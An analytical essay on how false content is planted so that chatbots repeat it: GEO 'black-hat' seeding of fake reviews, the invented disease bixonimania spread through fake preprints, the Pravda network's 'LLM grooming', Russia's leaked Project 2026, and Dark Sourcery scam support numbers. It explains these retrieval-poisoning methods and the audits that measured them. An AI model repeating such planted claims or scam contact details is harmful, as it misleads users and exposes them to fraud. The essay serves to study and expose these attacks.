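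In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, legal scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) argue that existing law covers invented rankings, scores and expert reviews. On their reading, a regulator who brings a false-advertising case needn't prove that a chatbot cited the page or that a customer believed it. Proving that a company disrupted an AI service takes more evidence, such as repeated tests over time and records of what the company published. They add that a chatbot quoting something false doesn't automatically amount to disruption. The Chaoyang regulator reportedly did find that the invented figures had interfered with AI search products, which seems to be harder to prove than false advertising.

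It is also unclear whether GEO counts as advertising. Shen Cheng, a lawyer, compared the situation in the 21st Century Business Herald to paid search before the Wei Zexi case. Wei, a student with cancer, found a hospital near the top of Baidu's results, spent almost 200,000 yuan there on a treatment that was already obsolete abroad, and died. China afterwards required search companies to label paid results. A similar label would be harder to apply to GEO. Baidu knew which results were adverts because it sold them, but a GEO client pays an outside firm, and the chatbot company may never learn about it.

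### Where honest GEO ends

Practitioners object to using Liqing to judge the whole field. *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？* (宋 and 王, 2026) draws on interviews with nine leading providers and separates "white-hat" GEO, which uses good content and clear structure to earn a fair recommendation, from "black-hat" GEO, which pollutes the sources. A company can reasonably publish its specifications in a form that models can easily read, or correct an error that chatbots keep repeating about it.

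Wang Dingtao's description of the customers supports this. Many are new or second-tier brands that can't afford to advertise on large platforms and that a chatbot is unlikely to find without help. If they all stayed out of GEO, chatbots would mostly recommend companies that were already famous. But he also notes that health products and cosmetics are popular with GEO clients because margins are high and industry standards are immature.

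The Apollo-9 is an easy case because everything about it was false, but a provider can also mislead people with true statements. 陈 and 朱 give the example of a company that pays to spread selected facts across many platforms, none of them plainly false, until chatbots' answers become one-sided. Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes judging GEO by transparency, legitimacy and proportionality as well as truth. Transparency would most directly address the false appearance of agreement between sources, since eleven favourable articles are much less persuasive once it is clear that the seller paid for all of them.

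One leading provider told the 21st Century Business Herald that it checked every article and published nothing false. Asked about negative reviews, it said it could bury a complaint such as "slow service" under a large batch of positive articles and, with the client's authorisation, report the original post and get it deleted. Even if every article were accurate, someone asking a chatbot about the company might never learn that its customers had found it slow.

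## Bixonimania, an invented disease in fake research papers

Two years before the fake expert reviews of the Apollo-9, the Swedish medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström tried a similar deception that relied on the authority of science rather than that of product testers. She works at the University of Gothenburg and lectures to students, mostly in medicine and psychology, on where language models get their data. In a Scientific American podcast interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says that few of her students and not many people who work in AI understood where the data came from. She wanted an example she could trace from a passing mention of a disease to a chatbot's diagnosis.

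So she and her team invented bixonimania, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much exposure to blue light, such as from screens. They first used the name in a Medium blog post in March 2024. They then wrote two preprints, papers that researchers put online before peer review. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April, 11 days after they submitted it. It describes an image-recognition model that detects the disease with 92% accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and reports a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light made participants' eyelids 15% more pigmented.

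Chatbots were describing the disease before the end of April. Most people heard about it only two years later, when the journal Nature published a report by Chris Stokel-Walker on 7 April 2026. The second preprint was withdrawn three days later because of "fabricated and non-authentic content", according to the server's *Withdrawn* notice. According to Upworthy's *A researcher published a paper on a made-up disease*, Osmanovic Thunström herself decided to withdraw the papers. She keeps copies where people can read them but web crawlers can't collect them.

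### The warnings in the papers

Osmanovic Thunström wanted any doctor to see that the disease was fake, so she gave it a name ending in "mania", a psychiatric term that nobody would use for an eye condition. She named the lead author Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which she says Google Translate turns into "the Lying Loser", and gave him a post at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. Both papers credit their funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and to the University of Fellowship of the Ring. The first also thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy for her lab on board the USS Enterprise.

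The papers also contain plain admissions that they are fake. The first paper follows its 92% figure with the remark that this is impressive "as this entire paper is made up". One of its references is labelled "(Fictional Reference)". The trial in the second paper recruited "fifty made-up individuals" and had what the paper's title calls an "r-BS design".

Other errors take some knowledge to spot. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. The second paper groups its participants by Fitzpatrick skin type but uses letters such as Q and Z, while the real scale has six types numbered I to VI.

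Neither abstract contains any of the plain admissions, though, and the abstract is the part a search result is most likely to show. A snippet from either one would look like a summary of ordinary research. That could explain some of the false answers if the chatbots received only a snippet, but not if they had the full text in context. The accounts of the experiment don't include records of what each chatbot retrieved.

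Osmanovic Thunström consulted an ethics consultant, physicians and patients before she began. She kept the experiment small, with a few posts and no mass campaign. The supposed remedy was harmless. According to the first paper, most people recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. But the paper also claims that doctors often confuse bixonimania and conjunctivitis, which might encourage someone with a real infection to wait. The papers also stayed online for about two years. She has said she worried about being blamed for a controversial experiment, and she asked readers to consider her precautions.

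### What the chatbots answered

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several answers that Nature collected from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light exposure, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of the questions named the disease, while others asked only about eyelid discoloration from blue light.

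A question about bixonimania by name implies that the disease exists, and a model may go along with an invented term even if no page describes it. Copilot could have produced its sentence that way. Gemini's answer is better evidence because it connects the name with blue light, a connection only Osmanovic Thunström's team had made. Unless the question mentioned both, Gemini almost certainly got one of them from the planted pages. Asking about a second invented disease, with no pages about it, would have shown how often the chatbots simply agreed with the question. None of the accounts mentions such a control.

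Osmanovic Thunström also tried describing symptoms without naming the disease. When she said her eyelids were red or pink, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled these out, saying for instance that she wasn't in pain. The conversation then turned to her screen time, and she mentioned she was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. The chatbot went through other conditions, including hyperpigmentation, before suggesting bixonimania.

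The chatbot supplied the name itself, but only after she had rejected the more likely diagnoses and mentioned blue light. A worried patient might well keep asking as she did, but none of the accounts identifies a real patient who received this diagnosis. Upworthy's headline, which continues "Then people started getting diagnosed", overstates the evidence.

According to Upworthy, Osmanovic Thunström has screenshots in which Copilot and Gemini still refer to bixonimania as a "recently" proposed or described condition. That wording is a bit more cautious than Copilot's in 2024, but Upworthy doesn't date the screenshots or give the questions. Several chatbots reportedly began to correct the claim after Nature's report. There are too few answers, with different wordings on different dates, to tell a real change in the chatbots from ordinary variation.

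### A citation in a medical journal

By the end of 2024, the disease had reached the peer-reviewed literature. On 27 November, the journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in northern India. They found that patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, against 3.1 hours for mild cases. They then described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" (POM is periorbital melanosis, the medical name for dark circles) and cited the second preprint. Their reference list gives the preprint's full title, including the words "r-BS design".

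The preprint's abstract ends by saying that further research "is warranted". The Cureus article says that research on the mechanism "is underway", which is a new false detail, since nobody was doing any such research.

The Cureus article also lacked the fake papers' warnings, such as the Sideshow Bob Foundation in the acknowledgements. A chatbot that retrieved it would find one sentence stating bixonimania as fact in a study of real patients. Anyone counting sources would now find two groups of authors who apparently agreed, one of them in a peer-reviewed journal.

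But the second source added no evidence, just as extra reviews by the same author added none for the Apollo-9. Banchhor and colleagues seem to have taken the claim entirely from the preprint. They recorded the colour of each patient's dark circles, but pink wasn't one of their categories.

Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made language models treat the disease as more real, because a peer-reviewed journal had now mentioned it. This is plausible, but she doesn't compare their answers before and after November 2024. The chatbots had already repeated the claim without the citation, seven months before the article came out.

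How the article came to cite the preprint is also unknown. Osmanovic Thunström has criticised researchers who cite AI-generated references without reading them, and admits that AI summaries of her own papers have fooled her. If a chatbot suggested this reference, its error ended up in an article that other chatbots could learn from. But the preprint was also on Google Scholar, so the authors could have found it themselves and read only the abstract.

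Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. According to the journal's *Retraction* (2026), the editors lost confidence in the work because it had three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease". The authors disagreed with the decision.

### How much the form of a source matters

Osmanovic Thunström set out to make something that looked credible to an AI system and to a person who didn't read closely. She invented a university because she knew universities rank highly as sources, and a named researcher because people trust researchers more than companies. She also put the word "bixonimania" in several places so that it wouldn't depend on a single page.

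Most papers with an abstract, a control group and *p*-values report real work, so a model trained on many of them will learn that statements in this form are usually reliable. Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues found that models judge where a passage comes from largely by how it sounds. Form is a less reliable guide now that a language model can generate text that looks like research in seconds. The second preprint contains the phrase "made-up" three times, among paragraphs on randomisation, blinding, ethical approval and statistical tests. If a system summarises the paper to answer a question about what causes bixonimania, it will probably keep the claim about blue light and omit the acknowledgements.

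Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested a related weakness on a much larger scale in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. As Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the study, which researchers at this New York hospital group led, they gave models three kinds of text containing false medical claims:

- real hospital discharge notes, each with one invented recommendation added
- common health myths from Reddit
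- 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked

One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance. The researchers also worded each case in several ways, from neutral to emotional or leading.

Mount Sinai says the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts. The journal's own text, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, as does HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*. The larger numbers are probably correct.

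Overall, the models accepted the false information in about 32% of cases, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*. The rate was almost 47% for the discharge notes and 9% for the Reddit myths. The weakest model accepted 63.6% of the false claims, while OpenAI's GPT models did best. The models were generally better at catching the error when the researchers backed a claim with an openly fallacious argument than when they used a neutral prompt.

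Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes that the way a claim is worded affects these models more than whether it is true. But form may not explain the whole gap between 47% and 9%, because the claims differed too. A common myth from Reddit has usually been corrected many times online, and the models may have learned those corrections in training. An invented recommendation in one patient's notes has not been corrected online, and it is a single false sentence in an otherwise genuine document. Putting identical claims into a discharge note and a Reddit post would measure the effect of form more cleanly.

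The prompts also contained the false text from the start, so the study measures what a model does with a false document but not whether a search would have found it. In the bixonimania case, a search had to find the fake papers and the model had to repeat their claims.

### Training data or live search

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around how language models are trained. She describes Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected text from the web since 2007 and whose archive developers use to train language models. She reasoned that whatever entered the archive could eventually appear in a chatbot's answers. Upworthy describes the experiment as planting false ideas in training data.

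The chatbots were repeating the claim within weeks of the first blog post. That was too soon for them to have learned it in training, since developers usually need months to collect data, train a model and release it. Live search is a much better explanation for any early answers that drew on the planted pages. Some may have drawn only on the blog, because the first preprint wasn't online until 26 April.

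For later answers, either route is possible. NYU Langone, another New York hospital group, describes a study in Nature Medicine in which corrupting 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation significantly raised the risk of harmful answers. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, that would be 10 million tokens, while the two preprints together have several thousand. Osmanovic Thunström had expected too few mentions for the name to show up. But nearly everything online about bixonimania before 2026 was false, so a model that learned anything about the disease would have had no correct account to offset it.

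Testers could have checked whether a model learned about the disease in training or found it through web search by asking the same model with search switched off. If it then gave the invented details without any hint in the question, it must have learned them in training. A model whose training data ended before March 2024 would serve as a control, because it couldn't have seen the name.

Researchers can no longer run this test cleanly on bixonimania because the disease now has a Wikipedia page and extensive press coverage, almost all of which explains that it is fake. A chatbot that gives the right answer today may only have found one of those articles, and a newer model may have learned the correction in training. To find out whether chatbots have got better at spotting fake papers, researchers would have to invent another disease and keep it out of the news until they had finished.

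## The Pravda network and Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

Osmanovic Thunström got an invented disease, bixonimania, into chatbots' answers with a blog post and two fake papers. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites named after the Russian word for "truth", publishes millions of articles a year. Many of them deal with the war in Ukraine and other subjects that reporters around the world also cover, so its false claims often compete with accurate ones, unlike those on the hot-dog page and in the bixonimania papers.

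VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a language model for European languages, VIGINUM found more than 190 sites. UTS (2025), an Australian university, gives a lower count of 182 domains across 74 countries. Some of the sites are named after NATO, Donald Trump or Emmanuel Macron. They publish little original material and instead, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year, or about 10,000 a day, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian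 networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

Few people read the Pravda network's sites, which are hard to use. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, argue that this is because the sites are meant for machines. Researchers use the term LLM grooming for flooding the web with text so that large language models learn it in training or retrieve it when they search. As evidence, Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan is best known for running fake American local newspapers, and his hopes for AI don't show why somebody else built the Pravda network.

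Some researchers think the network's purpose is to show Western observers how influential Russia is, according to *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*. Leaked Russian files obtained by the investigative outlet VSquare give this some support. They include a message saying that influence campaigns help Russia "maintain the image of a superpower". A network with that purpose would benefit from alarmed headlines about chatbots even if no chatbot ever repeated its claims.

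### What each study tested

NewsGuard, the company where Sadeghi and Blachez work, rates the reliability of news sites and regularly tests chatbots on false claims. It tests each claim with three kinds of prompt. An innocent prompt is a neutral question about the claim, a leading prompt is a request for more information worded as if the claim were true, and a malign prompt is a request for help spreading the claim, such as by writing an article that presents it as fact.

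For its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread and put each to ten chatbots in all three ways, which gave 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of the answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. All ten repeated some of the network's claims, and UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that seven cited Pravda articles as sources.

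NewsGuard had found almost the same rate nine months earlier with claims from Dougan's fake newspapers. That audit used 19 false stories and 570 prompts, according to Futurism's *Top Chatbots are Parroting Russian Propaganda, Report Finds*. *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* (Sankaran, 2024) describes one of the stories, in which a nonexistent Secret Service agent finds a wiretap at Trump's Mar-a-Lago home. Since a different group of sites produced a similar rate, the one-third rate may reflect how chatbots handle this kind of test more than anything special about the Pravda network.

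Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower rate. Their study appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in August 2025, but they collected all the answers on 22 April. They used 13 prompts:

- five adapted from NewsGuard's report
- three about false claims that major news outlets had widely debunked
- five about details too obscure for anyone to have debunked, such as particular claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia

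Researchers entered each prompt into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, because a chatbot's answers to the same prompt can vary. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) measured how often chatbots cite Russian state sources. He works for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. He asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek a neutral, a biased and a malicious question about each of five subjects (NATO, peace talks, refugees, war crimes and Ukrainian conscription) in five languages. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source he attributed to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT or a site tied to Russian intelligence.

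| Study | Questions | Answers | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims from the Pravda network, each worded three ways | 450 from ten chatbots | Answers that repeated the claim | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, ten on narrow claims and three on widely debunked ones | 416 from four chatbots | Answers that supported the claim | 5% |
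| Alyukov and colleagues | The same | The same | Answers that cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions about the war, in five languages | 300 from four chatbots | Answers that cited a Russian state-linked source | 18% |

### Why the rates differ so much

ISD's 18% doesn't mean that 18% of the answers were false. A chatbot explaining the obstacles to peace may reasonably cite the Russian government on what that government wants. It may also cite a propaganda site to debunk it, as often happened in the Harvard study. Only four of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site used it to support a false claim. But about a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified it as a source of disinformation.

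The wording of the questions had a large effect. In ISD's test, 11% of answers to neutral questions cited a Russian state-linked source, compared with 18% for biased questions and 24% for malicious ones. One malicious prompt asked for sources on Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks in Europe, which is hard to answer without citing people who make such claims. A researcher could therefore report anything from 11% to 24% for the same chatbots by changing the mix of questions. NewsGuard gives malign prompts the same weight as innocent ones, so a third of the answers it counts are replies to a user openly trying to spread the claim. Those answers help show whether a propagandist can use a chatbot as a writing assistant, but they shouldn't be included in an estimate of how often an ordinary reader is misled.

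The choice of chatbots also affects the results. The ten chatbots NewsGuard tested included smaller products such as Inflection's Pi, which did worst in the August 2025 audit, the first with published results for each chatbot. In the Harvard study, Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, which works out to 14 of the study's 21 false answers. With a different fourth chatbot, the overall rate could easily have been half as high.

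The Harvard sample also covers only 13 claims. Each question was asked 32 times, which gives a good idea of how consistent the chatbots are but doesn't broaden the sample. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard had a separate category for debunks, so any miscounting would have come from how it sorted individual answers. Outsiders can't check this because NewsGuard didn't publish its full prompts or coding rules.

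None of these studies estimates how often people get Russian falsehoods from chatbots in everyday use. That depends on how often people ask about such claims as well as how often chatbots repeat them. If, for example, one question in a thousand were about such a claim and the chatbot repeated it a third of the time, users would get one of these falsehoods about once in 3,000 questions. The chatbot companies could work out the real figure from their logs, but they haven't published it.

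### Seeding or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues think data voids, questions on which the web has little reliable material, explain the Pravda citations better than grooming does. If grooming worked, they argue, chatbots should cite Pravda sites in response to all sorts of prompts. But of the 34 citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts, 20 from their own obscure ones, and none from prompts about the three widely debunked claims. ISD's result fits this explanation well, since its questions were about broad subjects and only two links in its study led to the Pravda network.

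Their argument is good evidence that volume alone doesn't get the network into answers on well-covered subjects. But I don't think it counts against seeding as an explanation, because seeding and data voids aren't really rival explanations.

 A data void explains why a chatbot picked up a page, and seeding explains how the page got there. Germain's hot-dog test involved both.

Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject, whereas a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day can fill data voids without targeting them, because some of its articles will be about details that nobody else has covered and will rank highly for the few questions about them. The researchers accept that they can't rule out deliberate targeting. The Cipher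 Brief bases its case for concern on this concession, arguing that the 5% of false answers fall in exactly the gaps that Russia is trying to fill.

The practical disagreement is over how much harm this can do. According to Alyukov and colleagues, a user has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic, and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail, which won't happen often. That fairly describes questions about laboratories in Armenia, but breaking news can be both popular and short of reliable coverage for a few days. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false story spread that flight-tracking data showed China sending military aid to Iran by cargo plane. NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about the story six days after it first appeared, and six of them repeated it as fact.

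In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". He hadn't, but six said he had, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. The story came from Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation, and the Pravda network spread it.

The same article says that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and later cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. If so, blocking a list of websites didn't keep the material out. But in the Harvard researchers' test in late April, Copilot produced almost all the Pravda citations. Either Copilot had stopped only for some questions or it had started again.

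Only four of the 21 false answers in the Harvard study relied on a Pravda link, and even a citation doesn't prove that the Pravda page caused the error. The other 17 may have come from different sites with the same story, from training data or from a chatbot accepting a false premise in the question. Alyukov and colleagues consider hallucination unlikely because several chatbots made the same mistake on the same prompts. That makes independent inventions unlikely, but several chatbots could easily accept the same false premise.

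The studies can't show much about the effect of training either, because the chatbots could search the web while they answered. Some indirect evidence suggests that training matters. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers, and false articles might have the opposite effect. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM* removed the Pravda domains from their training data for this reason, and believe they were the first to filter out Russian state propaganda in this way.

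### Fewer refusals and more false answers

NewsGuard's regular audits cover false claims in the news generally, not only Russian propaganda. In August 2025 the ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, because chatbots that could search stopped declining questions about recent events and answered from whatever they found, including propaganda.

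Correct answers also became more common, which the headline leaves out. If the chatbots repeated 18% of the claims and declined to answer on 31%, they debunked the remaining 51%. A year later they debunked 65%. So of the 31 percentage points that had been refusals, 17 became false answers and 14 became debunks. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, so they did get worse, but the share came well short of doubling. Whether users are better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

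Web search may not be the whole explanation. Perplexity already searched the web in 2024, when it debunked every claim in NewsGuard's August audit, yet a year later it repeated almost half of them. Euronews (2025) notes that NewsGuard's report doesn't explain the decline.

The rates also vary a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a false-answer rate of 20%, one month before the 35%. It is more likely that August's claims were harder than that the chatbots got so much worse in a month, so it is risky to infer a trend from any two audits. The results for single chatbots are even less reliable. The published percentages are consistent with 30 answers per chatbot, in which case Claude's 10% would be three false answers and Gemini's 17% would be five.

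NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate for January 2026 at a little over 28%, across 11 chatbots and ten false claims. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again in May, but its public summary doesn't give a rate.

### Chatbots against ordinary search

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with search engines, which the earlier studies did not do. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the US public broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran. They used no malign prompts. NPR also entered the 30 questions into four search engines.

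The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected a leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. NPR counted a search engine as failing if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot as failing if it didn't challenge the claim at all. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's AI Overview debunked most of the claims, but the summaries on Microsoft's Bing mostly didn't.

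The comparison with search engines matters for the argument over grooming because somebody who doesn't ask a chatbot will probably use a search engine, where the same propaganda is available. NPR found that AI answers and search engines cited state-linked media at largely similar rates. But its definitions of failure for the two aren't equivalent. NPR gives a search engine credit if any relevant link is sound, even though a reader who sees ten links has to work out which one to believe.

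Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers included useful context. Meta AI's answer to one question shows why NPR was strict about such answers. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, it attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. In response, Microsoft stopped producing summaries for the failed queries NPR sent it, which doesn't necessarily fix other queries.

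In August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published a different kind of test. Over five months, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about fake content and false claims it was checking, and recorded 39 major errors, many involving pictures and videos. For example, Grok identified an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer as real, and several models treated a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as genuine. Chatbots can make these errors by misjudging an image or video, even if no propaganda campaign is aimed at them.

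Full Fact also repeated its questions after publishing its articles, and some errors remained. Grok still said that a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant was real. Alyukov and colleagues recommend filling data voids with reliable reporting, but Grok's error suggests that publishing a correction isn't always enough. A chatbot may judge a picture without searching for articles about it, and a correction can take months to reach its training data.

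### Project 2026

Better evidence of Russian intentions came out in June 2026, when Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions for Kremlin-directed disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes a plan called Project 2026 to build Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks that would influence search engines and chatbots. Most of the files have no company logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed they were genuine.

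One document, on Germany, says the agency had created 200,000 web pages. It sets a monthly target of editing 100 articles for search engines and using them to "train" six AI platforms. It doesn't name the sites, and "train" is probably used loosely, since outsiders can't train a company's model directly. Another document proposes a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia that would accuse a leading politician of invented crimes, and predicts 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

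Bloomberg confirmed part of this. Internet records show that 42 websites in the agency's screenshots existed, almost all at the same Russian address. The reporters also found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, with pages copied from Wikipedia in Russian. The link between these three and the agency is circumstantial. The proposal called for hosting in Turkey, and the company hosting one of the sites had an office there. But the sites date from January, before the 14 April date in the proposal's metadata.

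None of this shows that a chatbot repeated anything from the project. The headline of Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence, although the article says that the operatives are "attempting" it. Bloomberg also doesn't connect the agency with the Pravda network. The hosting provider suspended the three Armenian sites on 9 June, two days after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, a target of Russian false stories, decisively won an election. Jacob Rogers of the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubts that such copies can last, because they don't have enough editors to keep them up to date.

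The Cipher Brief is right that the Harvard researchers collected the chatbots' answers in April 2025, 14 months before the leak. The leaked files make it harder to argue that nobody in Russia is trying to influence chatbots. But they don't change what the chatbots said then, and an agency that depends on government money has reason to promise a lot.

Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that she worries most about smaller languages, for which AI companies may lack the staff to spot manipulative sources. The evidence on language is mixed. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found that they repeated a false claim or gave no answer more than half the time in Russian and Chinese. ISD found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, all of them widely spoken languages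 with plenty of reliable news.

The agency measures its results on social media. By its count, a false story that Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskiy bought his mother two apartments in Dubai got 86 million views, including 10 million from posts by the agency's own contractors. Bloomberg reports no similar count for chatbot answers.

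## Fake support numbers and shops in chatbot answers

Fraudsters, unlike propagandists, need people to act on a false claim by calling a number or entering their card details. Someone who asks a chatbot for an airline's phone number is usually about to call it. In September 2026, the firm Vigilance Security published research on a criminal campaign that takes advantage of this, which it calls Dark Sourcery.

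Criminals fill the web with posts, PDFs, reviews and support pages that present the criminals' phone numbers, email addresses or login pages as those of a well-known company, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026). ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews have repeated some of these false contact details. The impersonated companies include Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Bank of America. Many of the pages deal with emergencies such as a cancelled flight or a blocked bank account, when people are in a hurry and less likely to check a number on the company's own site.

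The planted pages are on Instagram, Medium and Google Sites, in YouTube video descriptions, and on government and university websites. In IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*, Ariel Simon, Vigilance's vice-president of research, says that the criminals combine respected sites with forums, social networks and reviews. Like the eleven Apollo-9 articles, the pages then seem to confirm one another.

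### From a planted number to a stolen card

An airline booking shows how the fraud works, although the evidence for each step comes from a different case. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes research by Aurascape, an AI security company. Scammers had put fake customer-service numbers on hacked websites, in YouTube videos and in Yelp reviews. When Aurascape's researchers asked Perplexity for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave them a scammer's number.

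Vigilance's researchers called some of the numbers they found. The people who answered offered to help with a flight booking or a bank account, and might then ask for card details, according to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*. Some call centres offer to do what the caller wants but charge far more than the airline would, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*. A customer who gets the right ticket but overpays may never find out that he wasn't talking to the airline, so this kind of fraud is probably underreported.

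There is less evidence of actual losses. *Google's AI answers have directed some users to scammers* (2025) reports that Alex Rivlin, a business owner, wrote on Facebook that an AI Overview had given him a scam number. Frank on Fraud describes a victim, perhaps the same man, who found fraudulent charges on his credit card the next morning.

The evidence linking a complaint like Rivlin's to an AI answer is mainly the victim's own account of where he got the number. Vigilance matched chatbots' answers to the pages behind them, but nobody knows how many people called the numbers or lost money. A saved copy of one victim's chatbot answer, with the planted page it cited and his card statement, would connect a planted page to a victim's loss.

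A wrong number alone doesn't prove fraud, because chatbots also get numbers wrong when nobody has planted anything. The marketing agency Seer Interactive reported a 36% error rate in *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*. Chatbots also rarely decline to answer. Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, a chatbot version of its search engine, each gave a number 99% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 97%.

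Vigilance therefore counted an answer as an attack only if it contained false contact details and relied on a source that someone had apparently created to spread them. This rule should exclude most hallucinated numbers. With it, the firm found tens of thousands of malicious pages and attacks on customers of 374 brands.

The 374 is a count of brands, though, and can't be used to work out how often chatbots give scam numbers. The same question didn't produce the scam number every time, and a brand can be counted even if its scam number rarely appears. If a chatbot gives a scam number in 1% of its answers, a researcher who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). IlSoftware.it also points out that the figure is the company's own and not an independent count. The researchers concentrated on questions in English, so the count may leave out brands that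 criminals target in other languages.

Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible" because answers vary from one query to the next. That standard suits chatbots badly, though it is reasonable for ordinary software bugs. If a chatbot gives a scam number in 2% of its answers, about 20 of every 1,000 people who ask will get it, but an engineer who tries the question five times may see nothing wrong. OpenAI could check such a report by asking the question a few hundred times and counting how often the scam number appears.

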